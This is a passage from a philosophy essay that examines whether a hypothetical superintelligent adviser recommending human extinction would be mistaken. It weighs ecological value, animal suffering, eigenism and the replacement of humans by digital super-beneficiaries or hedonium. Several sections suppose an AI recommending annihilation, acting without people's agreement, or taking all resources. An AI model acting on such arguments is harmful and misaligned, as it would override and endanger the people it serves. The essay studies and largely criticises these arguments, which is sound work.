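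Valuing equality conflicts with the Slogan, but it is compatible with welfarism in Sen's sense, because equality depends only on how much welfare each person has. Valuing desert conflicts with the Slogan and also with welfarism, since what people deserve depends partly on what they have done.

*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends the Slogan against Temkin by arguing that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be understood in terms of how outcomes affect people. Equality of outcome cannot, so the levelling-down objection stands. This account is plausible for rights, since every violation of a right is done to somebody, but desert is harder to accommodate. Welfarists usually reply that punishment deters crime and reassures victims, and that people have come to value this means for its own sake. A critic can remove these effects by imagining a murderer who suffers without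 anyone else ever knowing. Some people will still think that his suffering improves matters. Others will attribute that judgment to a wish for revenge and accept the welfarist reply.

Equality and desert give an adviser little support for recommending extinction. An empty world contains no inequality, but it is odd to call it equal when nobody is left to be equal. Nor does what humanity has done to other species show that it deserves to end, because individuals deserve things for what they themselves have done, and extinction would treat a newborn baby the same way as a poacher.

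### A child now or a different child later

The most serious difficulty for the narrow person-affecting view is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a woman can either conceive a child now, whose life will have welfare of 40, or wait a year and conceive a child whose life will have welfare of 80. A life at 40 is well worth living. The later child would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. Call the first child Ada and the second Ben, and suppose the choice affects no one else.

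The woman has Ada. Waiting would not have made Ada better off, because Ada would never have existed. Ben never exists, so things have not gone worse for him. On the narrow view, then, having Ada is no worse than having Ben. Yet most people think it would have been better to wait, because a life at 80 would have replaced a life at 40.

The result looks stranger when compared with a case involving only one child. If the woman is already pregnant with Ada and refuses a harmless medicine that would raise Ada's welfare from 40 to 80, the outcome is worse for Ada by 40. On the narrow view, this outcome is worse than the alternative, but the outcome in the earlier case is not, even though both contain a life at 40 instead of a life at 80. Parfit thought it makes no moral difference whether the same person or a different one would have had the better life.

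The woman may have acted carelessly, as one reply holds, but that doesn't explain why the outcome is worse. If a storm had brought the conception forward by a year and no one had been careless, it would still seem a pity that the child had a life at 40.

A more promising reply is that existing can benefit a person, so Ben would have gained 80, while Ada gained 40. This is close to the wide reading of the person-affecting view, and it gives the expected answer. But if coming into existence can be good for people, perhaps it can also be bad for them, and someone defending the argument from human benefit can no longer treat it as obvious that extinction benefits nobody.

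Others revise the narrow view. Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, finds serious problems in each of Temkin's formulations and proposes an alternative in the same spirit. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, strongly disagrees with Parfit's broader conclusion that ethics should be more impersonal. Defenders of the simple narrow view must accept that waiting would not have been better, and few people will agree with them.

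All this is consistent with welfarism, since 80 is more welfare than 40. Sidgwick could have said that the woman should wait and still denied that an unseen landscape has any value. So learning from the non-identity problem that value can be "impersonal" gives no one a new reason to believe that beauty or species have value.

The example also compares one child with another, so it doesn't settle whether a world with Ada is better than a world with no child at all, which is closer to the question about extinction. But without the narrow view, the defender can no longer dismiss the adviser's recommendation just because no particular person would be better off.

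### Forests, libraries and the weighing claim

If some goods are nobody's welfare, many of them would disappear with human beings. Nobody would compose music, prove theorems or find out how life began. Sidgwick noted that knowledge can exist only in minds, though a person may care more about its growth than about who has it. Such a person would count the end of inquiry as a loss in addition to any loss of welfare. The end of moral agency would also be a loss beyond welfare if it is good that the universe contains beings who can act for moral reasons and humans are the only ones. Even Moore's beautiful landscapes would lose most of their importance, because he thought the enjoyment of beauty was worth far more than beauty itself.

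Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that it does not matter, from an impersonal perspective, when humanity disappears, so such losses would give no impersonal reason to postpone extinction. He thinks we can reasonably want humanity to continue for local and personal reasons, such as wanting successors who will think about us and our work. Someone who believes that each further century of art and science adds value will disagree. Their dispute is partly about whether such value accumulates, which one can doubt while accepting that art has impersonal value.

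Other impersonal goods might do better without people. Some environmentalists find value in whole ecosystems, such as the rain forest, and treat individual organisms as means to this larger good. *Value Theory* accepts that preserving an ecosystem can sometimes justify culling a species whose growth threatens the ecological balance, and humans are the most obvious example of such a species. Lynch and Wells complain that environmental ethicists forget that ethics is primarily practical, and they find a "more chilling reading" in the claims of those who reject a human-centred ethics. If an ecosystem such as a reef has value that competes with human interests, people ought to give up something for it, and the question is how much.

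Ecological value may also favour keeping people. *Value Theory* describes a case in which human beings could implant life on a barren planet such as Mars without losing anything themselves. On the environmentalist's view, a world with more life would be better. No other species on Earth could do this, or divert an asteroid that threatened the forests. An adviser might answer that it could do both without human help, in which case this reason for keeping people would no longer apply.

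So impersonal value allows for the possibility that extinction would be good, but does not show that it would be. For that, the adviser needs a further claim about weights. Leaving animal welfare aside, let E be the ecological value that the end of humanity would add, W the welfare that people would otherwise have had, and K the value of the art, knowledge and moral agency that would be lost. On ecological grounds, extinction is better only if:

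E > W + K

Moore's two worlds and Routley's last man provide almost no support for this claim, because they leave out W and K. Moore stipulated that nobody would ever see either world, and the last man is about to die whatever he does, so even a very small E would decide such cases. The case of the last people comes closer, since they use the forests. Lamb suggests that the intrinsic value of the wildlife could outweigh its usefulness to them, but they are dying out anyway, so they would forgo only a temporary benefit, whereas the adviser is asking people to give up everything. If human lives were on the whole miserable, W would be negative and the inequality would be much easier to satisfy, but the argument would then rest mostly on suffering.

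How large E could be depends on the theory. Moore thought the value of unseen beauty was negligible, and the traditional idea of a great chain of being gives more weight to species with more complex capacities. A strict species-egalitarian counts the flourishing of every species as equally good, and might conclude that one species should end for the sake of thousands. The defender can't rule this out by declaring human welfare infinitely more important. *Value Theory* is sceptical of such claims in general, because whatever makes a lesser good valuable at all seems to make it valuable enough to sometimes outweigh a greater one.

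The adviser also has to compare extinction with the alternatives. People could farm less land, stop trawling the deep sea and leave large parts of the planet alone. If that would achieve nine-tenths of the ecological gain, only the remaining tenth could count in favour of extinction, and it would have to outweigh the loss of humanity's future.

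## Whether only human benefit counts

Even if everything good benefits someone, the case for the benefit premise does not show that the beneficiary must be human. A meal is good for a hungry fox in much the way that it is good for a hungry child. Raz's humanistic principle limits value to contributions to human life, but that restriction needs its own argument.

Many people think that animals count, but much less than human beings. The argument from human benefit depends on the stricter view that only human benefit counts. If relieving a hen's pain can make an outcome even slightly better, then the end of humanity might be good because of what it does for hens, and a defender of the argument has to show that this gain is too small to outweigh what people would lose.

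### Equal consideration of interests

Singer (1974), in *All Animals Are Equal*, asks what the campaigns for equality of his day were demanding. People differ in strength, intelligence and kindness, so the claim that they are equal can't be a description of them. Singer takes it as a prescription to give the same weight to the similar interests of everyone an act affects. On this principle, a person's intelligence doesn't affect how much their pain matters.

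Singer sees no reason for the principle of equal consideration to stop at our own species. A stone has no interests, because kicking it makes no difference to its welfare, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. Having interests therefore requires only the ability to suffer or enjoy things, and any further requirement, such as intelligence, seems to Singer as arbitrary as skin colour. He uses Richard Ryder's word "speciesism" for letting the interests of one's own species override the greater interests of other species. Equal consideration does not imply equal treatment. For example, a pig can't vote, so it makes no sense to talk of its right to vote.

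Singer argues that reason, language and a moral sense can't justify counting only human benefit, because some human beings lack them. He asks whether a scientist who experiments on apes to save lives would be willing to use an orphaned human infant instead. An adult ape is more aware of what is happening to it than an infant is, and as far as anyone can tell at least as sensitive to pain, so a scientist who refuses can't be relying on the infant's present abilities. He might say that the infant will develop the relevant abilities, but the same is true of a fetus, and this reply doesn't cover a person with severe and permanent brain damage. Anyone who appeals to the intrinsic dignity of human beings still has to explain why all humans have it and no elephant does.

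Korsgaard (2022) rejects this argument but shares much of its conclusion. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, she says that an infant is a being at an early stage of life, not a separate kind of being, and that a person with dementia belongs to a rational kind even though he can't function as its members normally do. If she is right, a defender of the human premise could say that belonging to a rational kind is what counts. But she doesn't base moral standing on rationality. In her view, when people act for reasons, they treat their own good as worth pursuing simply because they are creatures for whom things can be good or bad. Other animals are such creatures too, so people must also treat animals' good as worth pursuing.

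She also thinks that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. A cow is no worse off without music or science, so having them doesn't make people's lives better than animals' lives.

Whether animals' interests deserve the same weight as similar human interests remains controversial, but the strict human premise gives them no weight of their own, which is very hard to defend. It implies that if the last man on Earth tortured a dog for an hour and then died, nothing bad would have happened, except perhaps to him.

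### May's argument for extinction

If animals also count, the adviser can make an argument that is unavailable when only human benefit counts. May (2018) makes this argument in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, though he doesn't mention AI. He writes that people are devastating ecosystems through climate change, spreading into land that would otherwise be intact, and breeding animals for lives of misery in factory farms. He sees no reason to expect any of this to diminish. His phrase "millions upon millions" understates the number of farmed animals. People slaughter tens of billions of farmed land animals every year, roughly ten for every person alive, and most of them are chickens.

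May counts art, science and the ability to wonder at the world in favor of human survival. He thinks losing them would make human extinction a tragedy, even if it were also a good thing. To judge how much they matter, he asks how many people it would be worth sacrificing to preserve Shakespeare's works, and answers that even one innocent person would be too many. He infers that art and science can't justify the torment of so many animals unless there is a profound moral difference between animals and people.

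The Shakespeare example is weak evidence. Many people would refuse to kill one innocent person to save five, but they don't think one life is worth more than five. They are following a rule against killing, and may be following the same rule when they refuse to kill for *Hamlet*. May's other example avoids this problem. If rescuers at the Louvre could save either several people or the art from a bomb, few would seriously consider saving the art. We can fairly conclude that lives matter more than paintings, but ending humanity would also mean losing human lives.

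May gives little weight to future human lives. He says that preventing people from existing is very different from asking living people to die, because people who never exist have no lives to sacrifice. But the hens that will hatch in ten years' time don't exist yet either. If their suffering is a reason for extinction, the happiness of people who would be born then seems to be a reason against it. Some philosophers give future suffering more weight than future happiness, and May needs a view like theirs but doesn't argue for one.

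The hens are also a problem for an adviser who accepts the narrow version of the benefit premise. A chicken bred for meat lives for about six weeks, so almost every chicken that extinction would spare would never hatch. If never hatching isn't better for that chicken, the narrow version leaves most of factory farming out of the argument. The remaining benefit is to animals that would exist either way, such as an orangutan whose forest people are about to clear. To include the rest of factory farming, the adviser must hold that a creature can benefit from never existing, or that a world can be better without being better for any particular creature. Korsgaard would object at an earlier step, because she rejects adding up goods across creatures.

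Nobody knows how the remaining animals would fare. Forest and grassland would spread over abandoned fields, and wild animals would multiply. May admits that nature is hardly peaceful, but says no other creature's predatory behaviour is remotely as deep or as widespread as ours. Even if he is right, a world without people might not contain less suffering. A cod lays millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of the young survive to breed. If the others can feel pain, and their short lives contain more pain than pleasure, more wild animals could mean more suffering.

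Let F be the suffering that the end of farming would prevent, and let A be the welfare, positive or negative, of the additional wild animals. W and K again stand for the human welfare and the art, knowledge and moral agency that would be lost. Leaving aside any value that ecosystems have of their own, extinction is better only if:

F + A > W + K

F is certainly large. But A could be negative, and if it is negative enough, the end of humanity would be worse for animals overall. Humans are also the only species that might one day relieve suffering in the wild. Korsgaard doubts that remaking nature would help, because she thinks that changing animals' natures extensively replaces them with other animals and benefits none of them.

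Even a large F doesn't show that humanity has to end. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why humans shouldn't simply stop destroying the world. May expects they won't, but this prediction is a poor basis for asking them to agree to extinction. People willing to forgo having children for the sake of hens would surely be willing to stop eating chicken. If the adviser were powerful enough to act without anyone's agreement, it could presumably close the farms too. Delight Springs (2026), a blog that discusses May's later thoughts on the question, asks whether people owe it to the future of life to stay and repair the damage they have done.

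### Williams and the benevolent visitors

We can prefer human beings simply because they are important to us, without claiming that they matter more in themselves. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which anything could be important. So on his view, people who feel that human life is insignificant because the universe is so large are as confused as people who once thought that the universe revolved around them.

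Racists also favour those they regard as "one of us". Williams replies that when racists had to justify themselves, they rarely gave race alone as a reason and instead made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

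This is a real difference, but Williams himself says that the preference could still be a prejudice. A racist who sincerely gave skin colour as his whole reason would be no better than one who made up a theory. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against several complaints by Julian Savulescu, including that he underestimates the similarities between speciesism and racism and ignores the arbitrariness of species membership. The charge of arbitrariness is less serious than it sounds, because who a person's parents are is also a matter of luck, and few people think that loyalty to them is a prejudice.

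Williams also attacks the impartial standpoint directly. Many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and is equally moved by all of it. Williams thinks that taking on that much suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide their actions would annihilate the planet if they could. He means this as an objection to the model, but a superintelligence might accept every step and recommend annihilation. A better response is that Williams's observer notices only suffering, and an observer who also took on every pleasure might not want to annihilate anything.

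Near the end of the essay, Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted visitors from space who know a great deal about human history. They may conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never get better until humans are gone. Williams doesn't claim that the visitors must think this or that human philosophers must agree. But a philosopher who rejects every preference for humans as a prejudice could not be sure that her own reluctance to agree wasn't also a prejudice. Williams says that "Which side are you on?" is the only question left at that point.

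The adviser is in much the same position as these visitors, except that people built it. On Williams's view, people can resist it without finding a mistake in its reasoning. They can appeal to loyalty to their species, which he regards as an ethical idea people already use whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. But it is less clear that everyone has to feel this loyalty. Someone might answer his question by saying she is on the side of the hens, and Williams gives no argument that would change her mind. He also acknowledges that group loyalty often comes with lies about outsiders and violence.

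### Partiality as a permission

A more modest defence is that people are allowed to favour their own kind, whether or not they ought to. In 1982 Samuel Scheffler proposed that morality permits people to give extra weight to their own projects. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, approximates this idea by giving a person's own welfare a weight of M + 1 and everyone else's a weight of 1. If M is 9, a person may refuse to give up 5 units of welfare unless others would gain more than 50.

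Extending this permission from individuals to the whole species is a further step. If we take it and keep the same M, humanity could refuse to end unless other creatures would gain more than ten times what humans would lose. This protects people considerably against the adviser, but there is no obvious way to decide how large M should be, and a large enough gain for animals would exceed any finite limit. People may also choose not to use the permission, so it would give no grounds for condemning a last generation that decided to have no children for the sake of animals.

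### Eigenism

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that partiality should be the ideal and not merely a concession. In his theory, each agent has a "pattern" consisting of the memories, relationships, values and traits that make the agent who it is. Other beings carry parts of this pattern to different degrees, and an agent should care about their welfare accordingly. For an agent with pattern u, the value of an outcome is:

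S_u = Σ c_u(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the welfare of being i, c_u(i) is its connectedness to the agent's pattern, and the sum includes every being that has welfare. The formula gives egoism if connectedness is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if connectedness is the same for everyone. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between.

For example, suppose Mara and her son each have welfare of 50, while ten hens on a factory farm each have −20. Mara's connectedness is 0.8 to herself, 0.19 to her son and 0.001 to each hen. Someone judging on behalf of one hen might use weights of 0.8 for that hen, 0.022 for each of the other nine, and 0.001 for each human. The alternative is a world where none of them exists, so its value is zero on every weighting.

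| Whose weights | Value if all twelve exist | Value if none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight of 1 for each | 50 + 50 − 200 = −100 | 0 |
| Mara's | 40 + 9.5 − 0.2 = 49.3 | 0 |
| One hen's | −16 − 3.96 + 0.1 = −19.86 | 0 |

Mara has good reason to prefer the world in which they all exist, even though the empty world has greater total welfare. Hendrycks's illustrative estimates support her preference even more strongly. He puts a person's connectedness to herself at 0.577, to the family dog at 0.0038, and to all the world's chickens and fish combined at 0.00036. On these figures, the dog counts for about ten times as much as all the chickens and fish together, and May's argument would hardly affect Mara's decision.

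Hendrycks estimates connectedness by how much information a being shares with the agent's pattern, dividing the credit for each piece among all who carry it. Memories that only a husband and wife share therefore count for a great deal, while knowing English counts for almost nothing because so many people know it.

Adelstein, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, objects to this division of credit. If someone tortures Bob and then creates a million copies of Bob in the same agony, the copies simply split Bob's share of concern, so the theory implies that creating them is hardly bad at all. The same happens with strangers who share only common traits with a community. Suppose that these traits make up a tenth of the community's pattern, that its ten members all have them, and that M strangers arrive, each with welfare of −20. Together the strangers contribute:

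0.1 × M/(10 + M) × (−20)

This comes to −1.8 for 90 strangers and −1.998 for 9,990, so the additional 9,900 miserable lives lower the newcomers' contribution by less than 0.2. Hendrycks wants such a limit so that a vast number of barely happy beings can't outweigh a smaller number of flourishing ones. But the limit also applies to misery, and it is hard to believe that the suffering of another billion hens matters so little just because their lives are so alike.

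Adelstein's objection about averages concerns what happens to the existing members. When strangers arrive, they take over some of the members' connectedness, so the effect depends on which group is better off. This resembles average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare. If the ten members have welfare of −100 and 90 strangers arrive with −90, the community's total changes by:

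0.1 × 90/100 × (−90 + 100) = 0.9

Adding ninety terrible lives therefore counts as an improvement.

Hendrycks could avoid both results, since he says eigenism doesn't have to penalize redundancy. Adelstein's objection to similarity would still apply, because a man would have more reason to save a stranger's child than his own if the stranger's child happened to be more like him. Hendrycks can answer that shared history usually connects a man more closely to his own child. But Adelstein also argues that a husband should help his wife for her own sake, not because she is partly him, and this seems right. Eigenism is also a strange basis for loyalty to humanity, because it gives almost no weight to any particular stranger, while Williams's resisters stand up for people they have never met.

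### Reasons for humans and reasons for anyone

These defences give people what philosophers call agent-relative reasons, which depend on the agent's own relationships or position, whereas impartial reasons apply to anyone. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and a conscientious doctor decides that another family's daughter needs it more than yours does. You have a strong reason to want your daughter to get it, and perhaps to appeal against the decision. But your love for her doesn't show that the doctor has ranked the patients wrongly.

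The argument from human benefit concludes that the adviser has made a mistake about what is morally good. An agent-relative preference can't support that conclusion. It supports only the claim that the beneficiaries who count most for us are human, so we may have good reason to resist. In the example, Mara's ranking doesn't contradict the hen's, and neither contradicts the calculation that gives everyone equal weight. Hendrycks lists as a central point of his paper that impartiality permits the replacement of humanity, and he responds by rejecting impartiality as a guide to action.

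Williams would say that there is no impartial standpoint from which the advice could be true. But then there is none from which it could be false either, and the adviser would not have made the mistake the argument attributes to it. Williams also allows that people might share some moral principles with his visitors, who could then argue from those principles. He quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. People who resist the adviser out of loyalty to humanity could be right in this sense, even if the adviser is right about which world is better.

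A superintelligence isn't human, so it has no reason of its own to be loyal to the human species merely as a species. It might still have duties to the people it advises. Hendrycks thinks that public officials hold their positions in trust for a particular community and betray that community if they sacrifice it for greater total welfare elsewhere. If an adviser to humanity has a similar role, recommending extinction could be a breach of trust, just as a defence lawyer would breach her client's trust by telling the court that he is guilty, even if he is.

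## Replacing humans with artificial minds that fare better

May weighs human lives against the lives of animals. An adviser could also weigh them against the lives of artificial minds that nobody has built yet. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. If artificial minds could fare much better than people on the same resources, total utilitarianism seems to recommend giving them all the resources. Unlike the ecological case for extinction, this argument is welfarist.

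### The derivation from total utilitarianism

1. The right act is the one that leads to the greatest sum of welfare.
2. A unit of welfare adds the same amount to the sum whoever has it.
3. Artificial minds could get more welfare than human beings from each unit of resources.
4. Resources are limited, so whatever people use is unavailable to artificial minds.
5. People don't contribute enough to the welfare of artificial minds to make up for what they use.
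6. So the right act is to give all resources to artificial minds, and human beings, who can't live without resources, die out.

The first two steps state the theory, and the other premises are predictions. A total utilitarian can avoid the conclusion only by disputing a prediction, for instance by arguing that people will always repair machines well enough to be worth the resources they use. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) include the same condition, writing that on a simple utilitarian view, people ought to hand over all resources to digital minds and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them.

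If the machines already exist, the transfer makes their lives better. This satisfies even the narrow version of the benefit premise, which requires that some particular being end up better off. A defender of the argument from human benefit can then rely only on the human premise, and must say that a machine's happiness doesn't count because the machine isn't human. If the machines don't exist yet, the adviser must also hold that adding happy beings improves the world, as total utilitarians already believe about human children.

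The derivation does not favour machines for being machines. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) considers the possibility that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and that people evolved to believe wrongly that they are happy. Total enjoyment minus suffering would then be highest, at zero, if nobody existed, and a machine that followed the theory would try to exterminate the other machines as well.

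### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

Robert Nozick raised this problem in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose a monster gets 1,000 units of welfare from your dinner and you lose 5 by going without. For a utilitarian, the monster should have your dinner, and the same reasoning applies to each later dinner until you starve. Nozick thought this result made the theory unacceptable.

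Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. But he noted that a larger population can produce similar results, and a million additional people are easy to imagine.

Shulman and Bostrom think "monster" is an offensive name for a being that can live extraordinarily well. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being out of resources than any human can. A "super-patient" has a higher moral status than a human, so an equal gain to it counts for more. The derivation from total utilitarianism doesn't require super-patients.

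Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. The simplest is that they may take few resources to copy and run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also enjoy life more. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many, so natural selection may have given animals pains that are more intense than their pleasures. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance.

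Other theories of welfare allow for super-beneficiaries too. If welfare is getting what one wants, a mind that wants only that there be at least fourteen stars is very easy to satisfy. If welfare consists of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, a digital mind might keep up more friendships over a longer life, or pursue harder projects without losing motivation.

Some of these examples are more convincing than others. Few people would agree to be replaced by a mind whose only wish is that there be fourteen stars, and many would instead conclude that satisfying such a wish has little value. The ease of copying digital minds is a safer basis for the argument, which then requires only that a digital life can be about as good as a human one and use fewer resources.

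*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the 2020 paper seems to confuse one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so together. Total utilitarianism treats the two cases alike, but other theories need not. Nozick's utility monster is repellent partly because a single glutton takes everything. A million digital minds with ordinary lives look less like a monster, and many people who reject utilitarianism still think that numbers matter when each individual has as much to lose as the others.

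Rejecting utilitarianism may not protect human beings either. Suppose a public fund divides 10,000 a year equally among ten people, who each need 500 to survive. Then 990 digital minds join the community, and each needs 5. Each share falls from 1,000 to 10, so the digital minds live comfortably and the people starve. This happens without anyone maximizing anything or violating property rights. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that avoiding such results would require favouring humans or restricting how fast digital minds reproduce. They add that human societies would probably restrict reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

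### Leaving humans a small share

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries all but 0.01%, which goes to humans. Suppose there is one unit of resources in total, from which machines would produce 10 units of welfare and humans would produce 1.

| Policy | Human welfare | Machine welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
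| Everything to humans | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything to machines | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01% to humans, the rest to machines | 0.0001 | 9.999 | 9.9991 |

Sparing humanity lowers the total by 0.0009, or 0.009%. People might hardly notice the difference between the first policy and the third, because a civilization of digital minds could be so rich that 0.01% of its resources would far exceed everything people have today. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human perspective, the third policy may be more than 90% as desirable as the first. They therefore favour making the third policy more likely and both extremes less likely.

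A strict maximizer still ranks extinction first, because 10 is greater than 9.9991. This holds even if a machine that already has almost everything would gain little from the last 0.01%, because the maximizer could use that share to run another machine, which would gain as much from it as the earlier machines gained from theirs.

Nick Bostrom discussed a cosmic version of this choice in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a machine that takes utilitarianism to be the true morality and converts the accessible universe into "hedonium". *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defines hedonium as matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the conversion would kill everyone. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals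 and converting a hundred billion other galaxies. He conceded that anyone who prefers this does not put acting permissibly above everything else, but thought they could still be "placing great weight on morality".

Häggström doubts that this position is consistent. Whoever chooses the preserve changes only what happens in the Milky Way, so the distant galaxies are irrelevant to judging the choice. The preserve might mean that 10^24 beings live well in this galaxy when 10^45 could have lived even better. If the theory is true, choosing it would be by far the most immoral act anyone on Earth had ever committed. Saying that the preserve gives up only a tiny fraction of the total is like excusing a murder because billions of other people are still alive. Häggström nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doesn't know what he would do himself.

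His objection is correct under total utilitarianism. In the example with machines that produce 10 units and humans who produce 1, a human reserve of size r lowers the total by 10r − r, or 9r, whatever else the universe contains. To justify the reserve, we need to value something other than the total.

Moral uncertainty provides a less direct justification. Someone who has 90% confidence in total utilitarianism, and 10% in views on which human extinction would be a catastrophe, might give up 0.009% of the total to avoid a 10% chance of causing one. Philosophers disagree about how to compare stakes across theories. Shulman and Bostrom note that some methods would still favour spending everything on super-beneficiaries, but they find it more plausible to set some resources aside for existing people.

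### Shiller's argument for peaceful replacement

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* reaches a similar conclusion without committing to total utilitarianism. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, and without human vices such as cruelty. He starts from the belief that people shouldn't enrich themselves, for example by continuing to heat the climate, if future generations would lose far more than present people gain, even if this changes who will exist.

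Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that people ought to greatly improve the welfare of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. To use the numbers from the example of Ada and Ben, if it would be wrong to cause a generation to live at 40 instead of 80, it is hard to explain why there should be no reason to bring about a generation at 80 instead of 40. One might answer that people must not make the future worse than it was going to be but needn't make it better. Shiller replies that when the future depends so heavily on people's choices, it may not have been "going to be" any particular way.

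Shiller argues that if artificial children would have much better lives and use fewer resources, having them is the beneficent choice. He concludes that people should engineer the extinction of their species. He doesn't want anyone forced into this. Nobody would have to commit suicide, and the last generation would have its artificial children for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty and says only that it would be the good and decent thing to do.

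He considers the reply that people could improve themselves instead. He thinks repairing a body that evolution produced would be harder than designing a mind from scratch, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. In the worked example, raising human efficiency from 1 to 5 wouldn't change the ranking, because machines would still produce 10. If life needs obstacles, designers could give artificial minds whatever limitations make a life go best, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those were exactly the limitations humans have.

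It is less clear that replacement would meet the condition of requiring only a comparatively small sacrifice from people. For many people, giving up the hope of children and grandchildren would be among the greatest losses of their lives, and an artificial companion might not make up for it. Shiller can reply that the gains to countless future generations would be much larger, but then he is asking people to make a large sacrifice for a larger benefit, and the climate example doesn't show that they should.

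He also concedes that people could keep small human communities for the sake of diversity. The species would then survive, so with this concession his argument supports a much smaller humanity rather than extinction.

### Successionism

Some people in the AI industry also welcome replacement. In the post *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the researcher Andrew Critch calls the acceptance of machines as a successor species "successionism". One example is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), when Sutton was asked about AI causing human extinction, he said that if people were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." On another occasion he called succession to AI inevitable and said that people shouldn't resist it.

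Sutton's first statement is conditional, and a total utilitarian could agree with it. His appeal to inevitability is weaker. If succession is inevitable, resisting it may be futile, but that doesn't make succession good, any more than being incurable makes a disease good.

AI Frontiers groups Sutton with the "accelerationists", who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use in the universe. If humanity's successors were brilliant but felt nothing, an accelerationist might call the result a triumph, but a hedonistic utilitarian would call it worthless.

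The essay, a guest commentary published on 9 September 2026, describes utilitarians in AI companies as the greater threat. Its best argument is that a compromise such as the 0.01% share may not be available, because no one can control the future that precisely. Suppose keeping humans in control guarantees their survival and produces 60 units of welfare, while handing control to machines produces 100 but carries a 30% risk that humans die out. If the 100 units don't depend on human survival, a total utilitarian who doesn't want anyone to die will still choose the machines and accept the risk of extinction.

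The essay's evidence about actual people is weaker. It lists friendships, marriages and past jobs that connect AI company staff to effective altruism, which it describes as utilitarian-aligned. Such connections show little about what anyone would do, and the essay accepts that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction. It also cites a proposal by Adelstein, who calls himself Bentham's Bulldog, to hand control to reflective AIs. Adelstein argues for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions, which is very different from giving them all the resources. The essay recommends Eigenism as an alternative to utilitarianism, so it is advocacy rather than a neutral survey of the industry.

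AI Frontiers also reports Critch's estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10% because AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better for the change. The essay cites no survey to support these estimates. In his own post, Critch makes a different prediction, that 1–10% of all humans will tolerate the gradual removal of people from the economy until machines have replaced them too.

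Supporters and opponents of replacement suspect each other of bias. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes a tension in people who are working to speed up powerful AI, expect to lose control of it, and still want to see themselves as good. They could relieve this tension by believing that their AI successors deserve to inherit the world. Shiller thinks people are reluctant to be replaced because they are attached to their own kind, an attachment similar to bias in favour of one's own race or sex. Both suspicions may be accurate, but neither shows whether replacement would be good.

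### People as containers for welfare

A common objection to total utilitarianism is that it treats people as containers for welfare. If you want only milk, you have no reason to keep a jug once you find one that holds more. Similarly, if only the sum of welfare matters, we seem to have no reason to keep a person when the same resources could support a happier machine.

A utilitarian can answer that welfare doesn't exist apart from the individual who has it, so caring about Mara's welfare is a way of caring about Mara. That is true, but in a sum of welfare, replacing her with someone happier still counts the same as improving her own life. If Mara has a welfare of 50 and is replaced by a machine with 60, the total rises by 10, just as it would if her own welfare rose from 50 to 60. The two outcomes are entirely different for Mara, and many people conclude that no gain to the machine compensates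 her. They often add that she has a right not to be killed.

The objection about containers is much weaker when nobody's life is cut short. In Shiller's version, existing people live out their lives and the humans who would have come later never exist, so there is nobody in Mara's position who could complain of being replaced. A critic of this version needs a reason to create more human beings, which that objection doesn't provide.

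Shulman and Bostrom point out that if Narveson is right that there is no reason to create extra happy people, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and we have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. But a strict version of his view also implies that people have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and most philosophers reject it because of such implications. A milder version gives existing people extra weight. In the worked example, a weight of more than 10 would put existing people ahead of machines for as long as those people lived, but their unborn grandchildren would not get the extra weight.

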